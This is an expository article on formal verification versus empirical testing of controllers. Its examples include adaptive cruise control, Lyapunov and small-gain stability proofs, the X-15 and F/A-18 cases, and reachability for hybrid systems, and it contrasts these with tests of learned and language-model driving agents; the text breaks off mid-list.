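# Formal verification of classical control systems and empirical validation of learned AI agents

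## What a proof claims and what a test claims

A control system measures a physical process and acts on it so that it behaves as people want. A thermostat does this for a room's temperature, and cruise control does it for a car's speed. Engineers gain confidence in such systems in two broad ways. In formal verification, they write a mathematical model of the system and prove that the model meets a precise requirement in every case it allows. In empirical validation, they observe how the system behaves and judge from that whether it does what people need in real use.

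Engineers write the rules of classical controllers by hand, and there is a large body of proofs about these systems. Learned agents, which range from small neural networks to agents built on large language models, acquire their rules for choosing actions through training, and confidence in them rests mostly on tests. Proofs and tests support claims of different logical form, and those claims can go wrong in different places. A car that keeps its distance from the car in front is a simple example of both differences.

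### A car that keeps its distance

Most car models on sale offer adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed on an open road and slows the car behind slower traffic. A radar typically measures the gap and a speedometer the car's own speed. The usual rule is to keep a constant time gap, so that the distance grows in proportion to speed (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025, *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*). The time gap is the time the following car would take to cover the distance to the leader at its current speed. The standard ISO 15622 puts it between 0.8 and 2.2 seconds, or 24 to 66 metres at 30 metres per second (108 km/h).

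Control engineers call the physical system under control the plant. Here it is the following car, with its engine, brakes and tyres. The state is the list of numbers that, together with future inputs, is enough to predict the motion. *OVERT* (2021), a paper on proving things about neural-network controllers, uses six of them for this problem: the position, speed and acceleration of each car. For the following car the equations are

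x′ = v,  v′ = a,  a′ = −2a + 2u − 2μv²

where x is position, v speed, a acceleration and the prime means rate of change. The controller supplies u, the acceleration it asks for. The car does not deliver u at once: its actual acceleration closes in on u with a time constant of half a second, and the μ term takes something off as speed rises.

The plant and controller form a closed loop, in which the controller's command changes the gap and the new gap changes the next command. Examining the controller alone therefore settles little about safety, since a command that is harmless at 60 metres may cause a crash at 10. In *Formal Techniques for Verification and Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan add an environment model for whatever acts on the loop from outside. In their cruise-control diagram, the environment is a lead car that can change its acceleration, and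 the speed and position sensors are also noisy. Such outside influences are called disturbances.

The last ingredient is the specification, a precise statement of what the system must always or never do. In *OVERT*, the gap at each of 55 time steps must be at least 1.4 seconds times the follower's speed, plus 10 metres, which is 52 metres at 30 metres per second. The specification does not cover comfort, the car behind, or anything after the 55th step.

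### Three kinds of controller

A policy is the rule an agent uses to turn what it observes into an action. The policy can change completely while the plant and the specification stay the same.

The most widely used hand-designed policy for this job, according to *Driving Towards Stability and Efficiency* (2024), is linear feedback on two errors, the error in speed and the error in spacing. One way to write it is

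u = k₁(d − Tv) + k₂(w − v)

with d the gap, T the time gap, w the lead car's speed, and k₁ and k₂ two constants that an engineer picks. The whole policy fits on one line.

*NNV* (2020), which presents a verification tool of the same name, replaces the line with a neural network that has five layers of 20 neurons each and issues a new command every tenth of a second. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero if it is not. Training sets the weights, of which there are roughly two thousand. The trained network is still a fixed function from a few measurements to one acceleration. It can be written out in full, but nobody could tell from reading it how the car would drive.

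The policy of a language-model agent is hard even to write down. *Jev with Foresight* (2026) describes a line of work in which a language model takes a text description of the traffic and outputs a driving decision. In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026) connected general-purpose models to a real Toyota Corolla on a cone course in a parking lot. The models had three tools: one returned camera frames and the car's speed and steering, one set steering, speed and duration, and one braked. A command ran for 5 to 60 seconds unless another replaced it, and the car kept moving while the model computed. The policy in this set-up includes both the model and the agent application around it, which adds its own instructions, tool interface and delay, so Ramabadran and colleagues compare pairs of model and application. The same camera frame can also lead to a different command on a later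 attempt, because the earlier attempts are still in the conversation.

### The two forms of claim

A proof about a closed loop supports a claim of this form:

For every starting state in a set X and every disturbance in a set D, the model's behaviour meets the specification.

This puts Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan's definition of verification in words. A "disturbance" here is a whole history over time, so D includes a lead car that brakes, eases off and brakes again at any moments. The stated range of disturbances and model errors is called the uncertainty set. Stability proofs, the classical kind of proof, have the same form, with a specification such as "the gap settles back to its target".

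*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) gives a worked example with two cars in one lane. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for systems that mix discrete decisions with continuous motion. In the model, both cars drive at speeds between zero and a maximum V. The lead car may accelerate or brake in any way within stated limits. The follower's brakes deliver at least a guaranteed minimum, and its controller runs at least once every T seconds, possibly at irregular intervals.

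The starting condition excludes cases in which the follower could not stop in time. A car at speed v that brakes at rate b travels v²/2b before it stops. Suppose, for illustration, that both cars are doing 30 metres per second, that the leader can brake at 8 metres per second squared and that the follower is guaranteed 6. The leader needs about 56 metres to stop and the follower 75, so the clear gap at the start must exceed about 19 metres. From then on, the controller may choose any acceleration that, roughly, would still let the follower stop in time if its next chance to brake came T seconds later. Otherwise, the controller brakes. The theorem is that the cars never collide from any permitted start, whatever the leader does within its limits and however long the trip lasts. The limits appear in the theorem as symbols, so one proof covers every set of values that satisfies a few stated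 inequalities.

A test supports something else:

In n runs drawn from a distribution P, k failed.

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, define the failure probability as the total probability of the disturbance histories that produce trajectories violating the specification. The fraction k/n estimates this probability, and statistical bounds quantify how far the estimate may be off for a given n.

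No value of k/n establishes a "for every" claim. In *A Framework for Test and Analysis*, Pezzè and Young (2008) give the example of a one-line program that adds two 32-bit integers, which has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs. They estimate that trying them all at one per nanosecond would take 30,000 years, but they rounded 2⁶⁴ up by a factor of about fifty. The correct figure is about 600 years, which is still impractical. A single failing run within the stated sets refutes a "for every" claim. A proof does not measure how often cases occur. If the specification is false for some case in the sets, an engineer cannot learn from that alone whether the case comes up daily or once in a billion trips.

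### What each claim depends on

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) lists three inputs to a proof: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to prove. The output is yes or no, and a no usually comes with a counterexample, though real tools may also stop without an answer. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) also treats the environment as a separate part of the proof task, which engineers write out to make the assumptions explicit.

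The model can differ from the system it describes. Prebet and colleagues found such a difference in the driving simulator that came with their case study. In the written description, the action "brake" always slows a moving car. In the simulator's supplied configuration, "brake" lowered a target speed by one notch, so a car doing 10 with a target of 20 would get a new target of 15 and speed up. A theorem about the written description is true but does not apply to that simulator.

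The uncertainty set can be too small. On ice, for example, the follower's brakes may not reach their guaranteed minimum, in which case the theorem doesn't apply. The specification can also be wrong or incomplete. If it only requires a safe distance from the car in front, a car that never pulls away from the kerb satisfies it.

A proof also depends on the proof tool, which engineers want to be sound, meaning that it never reports a false property as proved. *What the Proofs Assume*, which covers the machine-checked proof of the seL4 operating-system kernel, lists the consistency of the logic and the correctness of the proof checker among the assumptions. It rates both as much less likely to cause trouble than the assumptions about hardware and low-level code. Some assumptions about the physical world always remain, and these "have to be validated by other means".

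Learned systems make most of these inputs harder to supply. Seshia and colleagues note that for a car in rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible even to list the variables that an environment model needs. An environment model broad enough to be safe will produce many false alarms. It is also unclear how to specify a component that distinguishes people from other objects. They advise specifying the whole vehicle instead. The requirement "keep a minimum distance from every object" is easy to state and does not refer to any learned component. But for an agent that drives from camera frames, a proof about distance would still need a model of how road scenes become pixels.

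A test does not need a model of the system's internals, which is a major advantage, but its result depends on how disturbances are sampled. Corso and colleagues note that the distribution of disturbances comes from expert knowledge or from data. If real traffic differs from that distribution, k/n estimates the failure rate under the sampled conditions, not in real traffic. The usual statistics also require the runs to be independent. The runs in *DrivingBench* are not independent, because up to three attempts share one conversation and the operator prompts the model to reflect after each failure.

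A test also needs a way to judge which runs failed. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) uses a function that scores how safe each trajectory was. For cruise control, the function can compare two distances. On the cone course, Ramabadran and colleagues count progress only while the car is within 4 metres of the centre line, so any score they report depends on the width of that band.

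Finally, the count applies only to the system that was tested. Corso and colleagues explicitly assume that the system and its environment stay fixed. When engineers correct a fault, they may break something that worked before, and NASA's *Product Validation* mentions regression testing, the rerunning of earlier tests, as a guard against that. For a language-model agent, rewording an instruction may be enough to make the count no longer apply. Ramabadran and colleagues found that whether some models would drive at all depended partly on how the task was framed and how the tools' output was formatted.

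Tests in simulation share a proof's weakness because they also rely on a model of the real system. Road tests involve real tyres and real rain, but they cover only the tyre and rain conditions that the testers happened to encounter.

### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification from validation, and this distinction is separate from the one between proofs and tests. According to NASA, verification shows that "the product was done right" and validation that "the right product was done". Verification checks the product against every "shall" in the requirements, while validation checks whether it works for its users where they will use it. Pezzè and Young define verification more abstractly as comparing two descriptions with each other, and validation as comparing a description, or a running system, with actual needs. Because people make mistakes when they write specifications,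 a system can pass verification and fail validation. For example, an engineer might prove that a cruise controller never lets the gap to the car ahead fall below 2.2 seconds, and then find that drivers switch it off because other cars keep cutting in.

Verification in this sense includes testing, and Pezzè and Young class program testing as a verification technique. Formal verification is verification by proof. Usage also varies between fields. Corso and colleagues reserve "validation" for tests of full-scale prototypes in simulated operating conditions, whereas the textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, according to its publisher Penguin Random House, uses the word for both sampling and formal methods.

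Proofs and tests can each apply to both classical controllers and learned agents. Korbmacher and colleagues consider experiments with real cars essential for ordinary cruise control, partly because manufacturers do not publish their controllers and partly because sensing errors and delays affect how the cars behave. Corso and colleagues observe that engineers can verify properties of small neural networks from their weights, though networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for that. Prebet and colleagues extend their collision theorem to any neural controller that meets one further mathematical condition.

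It is therefore more useful to compare the evidence for different claims about the same system. For the hand-designed cruise control, a proof can cover how the controller responds when the car ahead brakes, but engineers need measurements to show that worn brakes on a wet road still deliver the guaranteed minimum braking. For the language-model driver in the Corolla, almost all the evidence about where the car goes comes from trials. But the code around the model, which rejects speeds above a ceiling and brakes when a command runs out, is ordinary software that engineers could in principle verify.

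## Stability proofs for classical feedback controllers

A feedback loop is stable if it settles back to its target after something knocks it away. Engineers were proving this property of control systems long before they had computers, and a plant with a single state is enough to show how the proofs work:

x′ = x + u

Here x is the deviation from the target and u is the controller's push. With no push, the deviation grows by a factor of 2.7 every second, much as a tilted broom falls faster the further it leans. If the controller pushes back with three times the deviation (u = −3x), the closed loop is x′ = −2x, and the deviation shrinks by a factor of 2.7 every half second.

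Control engineers usually write this plant as 1/(s − 1), where s means taking the rate of change, and call the 3 the feedback gain. This loop's equation is easy to solve, and the solution shows that the loop is stable. An aircraft has more states, its equations have no closed-form solution, and engineers know them only approximately.

### Lyapunov functions

In 1892 the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published a way to prove stability without solving the equations. The engineer looks for a function V of the state that behaves like stored energy: it is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls along every motion of the loop. For the example, V = x² will do, because

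V′ = 2x · x′ = 2x · (−2x) = −4x²

and this is negative unless x is already zero.

The same algebra can prove stability when parts of the system are uncertain. Suppose the actuator delivers m times the push that the controller commands, and m varies as the hardware warms up. Then V′ = 2(1 − 3m)x², which stays negative as long as m stays some fixed amount above one third. The proof covers any variation in m within that range. Or suppose that gusts add a disturbance w no larger than d. Then V′ = −4x² + 2xw, which is negative whenever the deviation exceeds d/2, so the deviation shrinks to about d/2 or less and stays there.

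Actuators also have limits. If the push cannot exceed 1 in either direction, the controller fails once the deviation passes 1, because the plant's own growth then exceeds the largest available push. Below 1, V still falls and the loop recovers. A loop's region of attraction is the set of starting states from which it recovers. For a nonlinear plant, engineers can usually prove only part of this region, by finding a bounded region of the form V ≤ c in which V falls everywhere except at the target. A motion that starts inside cannot leave, so it must converge to the target.

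The hard part of the proof is finding the Lyapunov function V. If the model is linear, meaning that every rate of change is a sum of fixed multiples of the states and inputs, solving one matrix equation gives a suitable V whenever the loop is stable. No general method exists for nonlinear plants, so engineers search for V using physical intuition or numerical optimisation, and some now train neural networks to serve as V.

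### Gain, phase and delay margins

A Lyapunov function shows that a loop is stable, but engineers also want to know how close it is to instability, which they usually measure with the gain margin and the phase margin. *Robustness Results in LQG Based Multivariable Control Designs* (Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans, 1980) defines the gain margin as the smallest constant factor that makes the loop unstable when it multiplies the signal going round. It defines the phase margin as the smallest shift in the timing of a wave, measured in degrees of its cycle, that makes the loop unstable.

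The Lyapunov calculation gives the gain margin of the example. The loop stays stable if the gain falls from 3 to just above 1, or rises without limit. For the phase margin, one trip round the loop multiplies the size of a sine wave at ω radians per second by 3/√(ω² + 1), which equals 1 when ω is √8, or about 2.83. If the wave also came back exactly in step with itself, it would continue forever, and the loop would be at the boundary of instability. It actually comes back about 70.5 degrees out of step, so the phase margin is about 70.5 degrees.

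Delay reduces this margin. A delay of τ seconds shifts the wave by ωτ radians, and 70.5 degrees is 1.23 radians, so the loop stays stable for delays below 1.23/2.83, or about 0.435 seconds. With a delay of half a second, its oscillations grow.

A large phase margin does not imply a large delay margin. Raising the gain from 3 to 30 improves the phase margin to 88 degrees, but it also makes the critical frequency ten times higher, which reduces the delay margin to 0.05 seconds. A computer that takes 0.1 seconds to respond would therefore destabilise the higher-gain loop, despite its better phase margin.

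US military specifications for flight control, as quoted by Lehtomaki and colleagues, require minimum margins because the mathematical model contains errors, the aircraft changes with its environment and with wear, and mechanics make calibration mistakes. Under these specifications, engineers varied one loop at a time and held the others at their nominal values. Lehtomaki and colleagues object that a change in speed or altitude alters the effect of every control surface at once.

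Checking control loops one at a time can be badly misleading. In one example with two control channels, the command in the second leaks into the first. If the standard plot is read like a single-loop diagram, it suggests an infinite upward gain margin and a phase margin of 106 degrees, however strong the leak is. But when the leak has a strength of 1,000, a stray link from the first channel to the second can make the system unstable with a strength of just over 0.004.

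### The small-gain theorem

A gain margin covers an error of one constant factor in the gain, and a phase margin covers a single shift in phase. Real model errors vary with frequency. For example, a model may describe slow motion well but fast vibration hardly at all. The small-gain theorem, published by George Zames in 1966, deals with all such errors together.

The engineer writes the real plant as the model times (1 + Δ), where Δ is the relative error. A wave that passes through the error comes out multiplied by Δ. It then travels round the rest of the loop and returns multiplied by the closed-loop response T, which for the example is

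T = 3/(s + 2)

If the size of Δ times the size of T is below 1 at every frequency, the wave shrinks on each trip around the loop and dies away. The theorem is that the loop then stays stable if Δ is itself stable.

The size of T at frequency ω is 3/√(ω² + 4). It peaks at 1.5 at low frequencies, so the loop tolerates every stable relative error smaller than 2/3. This limit is exact because a constant error of −2/3 cuts the control action to a third, which just cancels the plant's own growth, and the deviation never decays. The allowed error grows with frequency, reaching 340% of the model at 10 radians per second.

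The theorem is conservative because it uses only the size of the model error. In the example, the loop stays stable when the plant's gain doubles, but the theorem cannot certify this because an error of the same size with the opposite sign would make the loop lose stability. A delay is also a model error, and the theorem certifies stability for delays up to about 0.42 seconds, close to the true limit of 0.435 seconds.

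H-infinity design uses the theorem to choose the controller. The engineer weights each frequency by how large the model error might be there, and a computer then searches for the controller with the lowest peak in its weighted closed-loop response. Without the weights, the search would favour very high gains. In the example, a gain of 30 lowers the peak to 1.03, but the loop then reacts to fast motions, where models are usually least accurate. The structured singular value, written μ, helps when a system has errors in several known places. Treating them as one error would include combinations that cannot happen, such as an error in the rudder actuator that moves the ailerons. The calculation of μ keeps the errors separate, and 1 divided by the peak of μ is the size of the smallest permitted error that destabilises the loop. With the single error in the example, μ peaks at 1.5, so that size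 is again 2/3.

### An optimal controller and a lost guarantee

The gain of 3 also solves an optimisation problem. A linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) is the controller that minimises a running cost on deviations and effort, here the integral of 3x² + u² over all future time. If the lowest possible cost from a starting deviation x is px², then p must satisfy p² − 2p − 3 = 0. The positive solution is p = 3, so the best push is −px = −3x. The remaining cost, 3x², falls as the loop runs, so it is also a Lyapunov function.

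Every LQR design for a plant with one input is guaranteed to stay stable if the loop gain is multiplied by any number above one half, or if the phase shifts by less than 60 degrees (Tsitsiklis and Athans, 1983, *Guaranteed Robustness Properties of Multivariable, Nonlinear, Stochastic Optimal Regulators*). The proof is geometric. At each frequency, the size and phase of the signal after one trip round the loop give a point in the plane, and −1 represents a signal that returns at full size and in step. Optimality keeps every plotted point at least a distance of 1 from −1. If a plotted point is also at distance 1 from the origin, it is closest to −1 when the three points form an equilateral triangle, which gives the 60 degrees. On the line through −1 and the origin, the curve cannot pass between −2 and 0, so the gain has to fall to half or less before the curve can reach −1. The loop in the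 example has wider margins than the guarantee, with 70.5 degrees of phase and a gain that may fall to a third.

With several inputs, the usual robustness guarantee for a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) depends on how the engineer weights the controls against each other. Lehtomaki and colleagues give an LQR design whose gain margin is vanishingly small. Tsitsiklis and Athans extend the guarantee to nonlinear plants in which the control enters linearly, provided each control has its own quadratic penalty. They assume that the controller can measure every state exactly.

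In practice, sensors are noisy and some states are not measured. The usual solution is a Kalman filter, which estimates the state by correcting a model's prediction with each new measurement. Combining it with an LQR gives the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller. Suppose random noise of intensity 3 disturbs the example plant and the sensor noise has intensity 1. The best filter gain is then also 3. The loop now becomes unstable once the plant's gain falls to 5/9 of its modelled value, so halving the gain would destabilize it. The phase margin is 39 degrees.

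Could there be some weaker guarantee for LQG? Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, answered with one of the shortest abstracts in engineering: "There are none." His counterexample has two unstable states, of which the second drives the first, and a sensor that sees only the first. The same noise enters both. The optimal design has a control gain f and a filter gain d, both always above 4. If the actuator's true strength is m times its modelled strength, stability requires

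m < 1 + 1/(df)

Even with weights that keep the gains as low as possible, an actuator about 6% stronger than modelled makes the loop unstable. If both gains are 100, an actuator 0.01% too strong is enough. The margin shrinks as the engineer puts less weight on control effort or assumes more noise. Doyle remarked that control engineers had often thought these changes made a design less sensitive.

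The LQG controller is still provably stable and optimal for the model as written, but it has no guaranteed tolerance for errors in the model. Doyle concluded that engineers have to check the margins of each design. He also proposed improving the margins by designing the filter for fictitious noise, which gives up some of its accuracy. On his own plant, the margins return almost to the LQR values if the filter is designed for very strong noise that enters only where the control does.

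### Controllers that tune themselves

An aircraft responds so differently at different speeds and altitudes that one fixed gain rarely suits a whole flight. An adaptive controller adjusts its own gains as it runs. The idea had an early trial on NASA's X-15 rocket planes, which flew from 1959 to 1968. The third X-15 carried Honeywell's MH-96, an adaptive controller that raised its gains until it detected the start of an oscillation and then lowered them.

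On 15 November 1967, an X-15 rocket plane went out of control at 230,000 feet (70 km) and nearly five times the speed of sound. As it fell into thicker air, its adaptive control system set off a pitching oscillation that grew until aerodynamic forces broke the aircraft apart, according to The Aviationist's *That Time An X-15 Rocket Plane Entered Hypersonic Spin At Mach 5* (2017). The pilot, Michael Adams, died in the only fatal accident of the programme's 199 flights.

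The adaptive controller was one cause among several. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, also describe failures in the electrical power and the instruments, and flaws in the cockpit design, which affected the pilot's decisions. The crash is therefore evidence that a self-tuning controller can make a bad situation worse, but it provides little evidence of how often such controllers fail on their own. The remedies the accident board wanted included a heading indicator in the control room and medical screening of future pilots for vertigo, according to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*. Decades later, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, reproduced the aircraft's behaviour in a simulation with a detailed model of the MH-96, and designed an adaptive replacement that they call provably correct. Such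 a proof addresses the controller's part in the accident, but not the electrical fault or the cockpit displays.

General stability proofs for adaptive control came in the late 1970s, and a version for the example plant takes two lines. Suppose the engineer does not know what gain is needed and lets the controller raise it whenever there is a deviation: u = −kx, with k′ = x². Take V = x² + (k − 3)². Then

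V′ = 2x(x − kx) + 2(k − 3)x² = −4x²

and the deviation dies out from any start and for any initial k. The 3 appears only in the proof, and the controller never needs to know it.

But the proof assumes an exact model and a perfect sensor. Sensor noise keeps the measured deviation from staying at zero, and because the square of the deviation is never negative, k keeps rising forever. This is harmless in the model, where the gain can rise without limit. However, a real loop always has some delay, and with a delay of 0.1 seconds it becomes unstable once k passes about 15.

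*Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) showed this kind of weakness across the adaptive algorithms then in print. The published proofs assumed that the engineer knew the plant's relative degree, a structural property that determines how sluggishly the plant reacts to very fast inputs, for which models are least reliable. The algorithms also adjusted their gains by multiplying an error signal by another signal from the loop and adding up the product over time. If both signals contain a wave of the same frequency, the product generally has a non-zero average, so the total grows without bound.

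Rohrs and colleagues simulated a simple plant with one slow state that the controller's design accounted for and a fast, well-damped pair that it ignored. A command containing a wave at 16.1 radians per second drove the loop unstable, while a slightly larger wave at 8 radians per second did not. Even with a constant command, though, a small disturbance at 8 radians per second eventually made the loop unstable. The output first appeared to settle into a steady ripple for hundreds of seconds while one of the gains drifted, so a one-minute test would probably have missed the instability. They found that a weaker disturbance only postponed the failure.

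An earlier report under the same title, by Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), concluded that the physical system "will eventually become unstable" and that these algorithms were unusable for practical adaptive control. The journal version applies this conclusion only to the algorithms as published. It recommends them only where a known stable backup controller or some other "safety net" can take over.

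In a commentary printed with the paper by Rohrs and colleagues, Karl Johan Åström thought that the infinite-gain argument missed part of the problem. A constant command carries enough information to determine only one gain, but the controller was adjusting two. The gains could therefore drift together along a curve, without changing the response to the command, until they were large enough for the neglected dynamics to matter. Åström recommended checking whether the incoming signals are informative and, if they are not, adding small test signals or stopping adaptation. He summed this up as "don't fit a model to bad data". Rohrs and colleagues agreed that informative signals help, but warned that the tolerance they provide may be extremely small.

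Theorists then spent years repairing the algorithms. One repair, called projection, confines the gains to a preset range. In the example, a cap of 10 on k would keep the delay margin at 0.148 seconds or more for any fixed gain between 3 and the cap, enough to tolerate a delay of a tenth of a second. A gain that keeps changing needs a further argument. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues use projection in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* to prove tolerance of unmodelled dynamics for linear plants with measurable states. Even so, the MIT thesis *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics* describes obtaining margins large enough to be useful in practice as a problem that stayed open long after the theory's foundations were laid in the early 1980s. Adaptive control is nonetheless widely used in industry, according to a timeline from the IEEE Control Systems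 Society (2021).

### The falling leaf

The controller of the F/A-18 Hornet, a US Navy fighter, had good stability margins, but the aircraft could still enter a dangerous motion called the "falling leaf". In this motion, the aircraft rolls and yaws back and forth in step while its nose swings up and down, and it loses lift. FlightGlobal reported a Navy and Marine Corps test team's estimate that this and other out-of-control motions had caused at least eight F/A-18 crashes. Some pilots mistook the motion for a spin and switched on the automatic spin-recovery mode, which delayed recovery.

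In 2001 the Navy and Boeing revised the control law. The new version also reacts to sideslip, the angle between where the nose points and where the aircraft is going, and to how fast that angle changes. No sensor on the aircraft measures either directly, so the controller computes both from other sensor readings. The revision suppressed the falling leaf in aggressive test flights.

In *Susceptibility of F/A-18 Flight Controllers to the Falling-Leaf Mode*, Chakraborty, Seiler and Balas tested whether the usual linear analysis could distinguish the two control laws. They linearised a model of the aircraft, replacing its equations with the best linear ones near a steady flight condition. The linearised model cannot produce a falling leaf. Certification typically requires a gain margin of 6 decibels, a factor of two, and a phase margin of 45 degrees. Varying one loop at a time, they found that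 both laws easily met this requirement and had nearly the same margins. Calculations of μ with a separate error in each channel also gave similar results for the two laws. The revised law looked better only when they allowed errors that couple the channels.

In a companion paper, Chakraborty, Seiler and Balas (2011) returned to the nonlinear equations to compare regions of attraction, measuring each by the largest ellipsoid that fits inside it. An ellipsoid of size 1 extends to 10 degrees of sideslip, a 25-degree change in angle of attack and set amounts in the other five states. They obtained a lower bound on the largest ellipsoid's size by using a Lyapunov function to prove recovery from every state inside a smaller one. For an upper bound, they ran two million simulations of each control law, searching for the smallest ellipsoid that contained a starting state leading to loss of control.

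| | Original law | Revised law |
|---|---|---|
| Rudder gain margin | 20.8 dB | 20.5 dB |
| Rudder phase margin | 68.7° | 69.5° |
| Ellipsoid size with proved recovery | 2.006 | 4.299 |
| Smallest size with a failure in simulation | 2.298 | 5.895 |

The bounds from the proof and the simulations are close, so little uncertainty remains for this model. The proved region of the revised law has about 14 times the volume of the original's and extends to 21 degrees of sideslip instead of 14. The results depended heavily on the choice of Lyapunov function. The function derived from the linearised model proved recovery only for sizes of 0.005 and 0.008, hundreds of times too small. Chakraborty and colleagues needed a degree-four polynomial to get the figures in the table.

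These theorems apply to a simplified aircraft. The method works only for polynomial equations, so Chakraborty and colleagues fitted cubic polynomials to the model. Within the tested region, the error was below 10% at nearly 90% of points. They left out limits on how far and how fast the control surfaces can move, and they had no public data on how the aerodynamics vary with sideslip, which is central to the falling leaf. They also ran a fuller model from many starting states inside the proved regions, and it recovered every time. But a separate search on the fuller model with the original law found a failure at size 2.154, just outside the proved region.

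The work also came years after the crashes and the redesign, so nobody knows whether it would have caught the problem in advance. Chakraborty and colleagues' preprint, *Susceptibility of F/A-18 Flight Control Laws to the Falling Leaf Mode*, attributes the original oversight to a lack of suitable analysis tools rather than the lack of an accurate aerodynamic model. Their published paper, however, calls accurate modelling of the falling leaf an open problem and a significant reason why engineers could not predict it. If the published version is right, a better proof technique alone would not have prevented the crashes.

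### What makes the proofs possible

All of these systems have few states. The nonlinear F/A-18 analysis used seven, and Chakraborty and colleagues put the practical limit of their method at seven to ten. With seven states and cubic equations, the search for a degree-four Lyapunov function took nearly eight hours on a desktop processor. A degree-two function took seven minutes, and a linear model with the same number of states took under twenty seconds. Linear methods can handle many more states, but they miss behavior such as the falling leaf.

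The engineers also knew the form of the equations. The laws of motion fix most of the F/A-18 model, so they needed flight data only for its aerodynamic coefficients. The control law was simple too. In the simplified form that Chakraborty and colleagues analysed, the original law has eight non-zero numbers and the revised one has ten, while the small neural cruise controller from *NNV* has roughly two thousand weights. Because the law is a short formula, engineers can substitute it into the equations of motion and treat the whole loop as one mathematical object. An adaptive law is also short, but its gains become additional states, through which sensor noise could push the loop into behaviour its designers had not planned for.

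Finally, physics limits the errors. A control surface becomes more or less effective as the air pressure on it changes, but the aircraft's range of speeds and altitudes limits that change. Engineers can measure the maximum computing delay. Such facts let an engineer defend a figure like 2/3 for the largest relative error. The figure is still a judgement. Lehtomaki and colleagues complained that "there is no 'truth in modeling' law in systems theory", meaning that models seldom come with a statement of where they stop being accurate.

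The Toyota in *DrivingBench* meets several of these conditions because a car has few important states and its equations are well known, but the language model that drove it does not. In particular, there is no agreed way to measure how far a reworded instruction or an unfamiliar camera image is from the cases the model's designers considered, so an engineer has no error bound to use in the small-gain theorem.

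## Formal proofs about control software and switching logic

A stability proof applies to a controller's formula. Engineers implement that formula in a program that also changes modes, checks sensors, limits commands and hands control back to a person. A numeric overflow in this program can stop a flight computer, however good the stability margins are. Switching back and forth between two controllers that are each stable can also make the loop unstable.

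### Proofs about code

In model checking, a tool checks the specification in every state that a finite model can reach. This suits the mode logic of a cruise control well, because it has only a handful of on/off signals, such as the driver's switch, the brake pedal and a radar fault. A typical requirement is that the system never commands acceleration while the driver is braking. If the tool finds a violation, it prints the sequence of events that led there. Larger models are difficult because each added signal doubles the number of combinations, and twenty on/off signals already have about a million. Modern tools can go further by handling large groups of states together as logical formulas, but the growth in states still limits the size of model they can check.

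In theorem proving, someone writes a proof as a chain of logical steps, and a small program called the proof checker accepts it only if every step follows from fixed rules. One proof can cover infinitely many states without enumerating them, but somebody has to find it. The seL4 kernel has only about 8,700 lines of C, according to *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026). *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the kernel took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify. The verification is still being extended, and in August 2026 Proofcraft (2026) announced a proof that the kernel's code for 64-bit Arm processors stops applications from learning information without authorisation.

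Abstract interpretation runs a program on sets of values instead of single values. If x lies between 0 and 10, the tool computes that x + 5 lies between 5 and 15, so it covers all possible runs at once. This loses some detail. For example, a tool that tracks only ranges computes that x − x + 1 lies between −9 and 11, although the answer is always 1. If the program divides by that expression, the tool warns of a possible division by zero. Sound tools produce many false alarms like this one, but they cannot miss a real division by zero.

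### Motion with switches in it

A thermostat combines continuous temperature change with discrete switching. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan model one as a hybrid automaton, a set of modes, each with its own differential equations, plus conditions for jumping between them. With the heater on, the room warms according to one set of equations until it is 5 degrees above the target. The automaton then jumps to the "off" mode, where other equations apply until the room is 5 degrees below the target.

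The natural way to prove such a system safe is to compute its reachable set, which is all the states it can get to from the given starting states, and check that none is unsafe. No algorithm can do this for every hybrid automaton, because even simple ones can act as general-purpose computers. A continuous variable can serve as a counter by storing the number n as 1/2ⁿ, so that halving the variable adds one to the counter and doubling it subtracts one. Two such counters and a list of instructions are enough to run any program. The automaton then reaches its "finished" mode exactly when the program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine whether every program stops. In 1995 Thomas Henzinger and colleagues showed that the problem is undecidable even for some automata whose variables change only at constant rates.

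Practical tools compute a larger set that is certain to contain the reachable set. For example, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² from 20 m/s stops after 40 metres, short of an obstacle 42 metres ahead. Suppose a tool divides time into one-second steps and assumes that the car travels each step at its highest speed during that step. The tool gets 20 + 15 + 10 + 5 = 50 metres. The computed set includes the obstacle, so the tool cannot prove that the car is safe. With steps of a tenth of a second, the same calculation gives 41 metres, which proves that the car stops before the obstacle.

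If the obstacle is only 39 metres away, the car hits it, so no refinement of the steps will produce a proof. But the tool returns the same "don't know" as it did for the safe car with coarse steps. To tell the two cases apart, the engineer needs either a better approximation or an actual run that ends in a crash. Finer steps also take more computing time, which grows quickly with the number of state variables. Tool comparisons therefore use few problems. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025) compares five tools on seven problems with nonlinear motion, three of which involve switching.

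### A braking proof

An engineer can avoid computing the reachable set by finding an invariant, a set of states that contains every starting state and that the system can never leave. If the invariant contains no unsafe state, the system is safe for all time. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan describe an approach in which a person uses insight to propose the invariant and a computer checks it.

A barrier certificate is a function B of the state that describes an invariant. It must satisfy three conditions:

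- B ≤ 0 in every starting state.
- B > 0 in every unsafe state.
- B never increases along any motion or jump, whatever the disturbances do.

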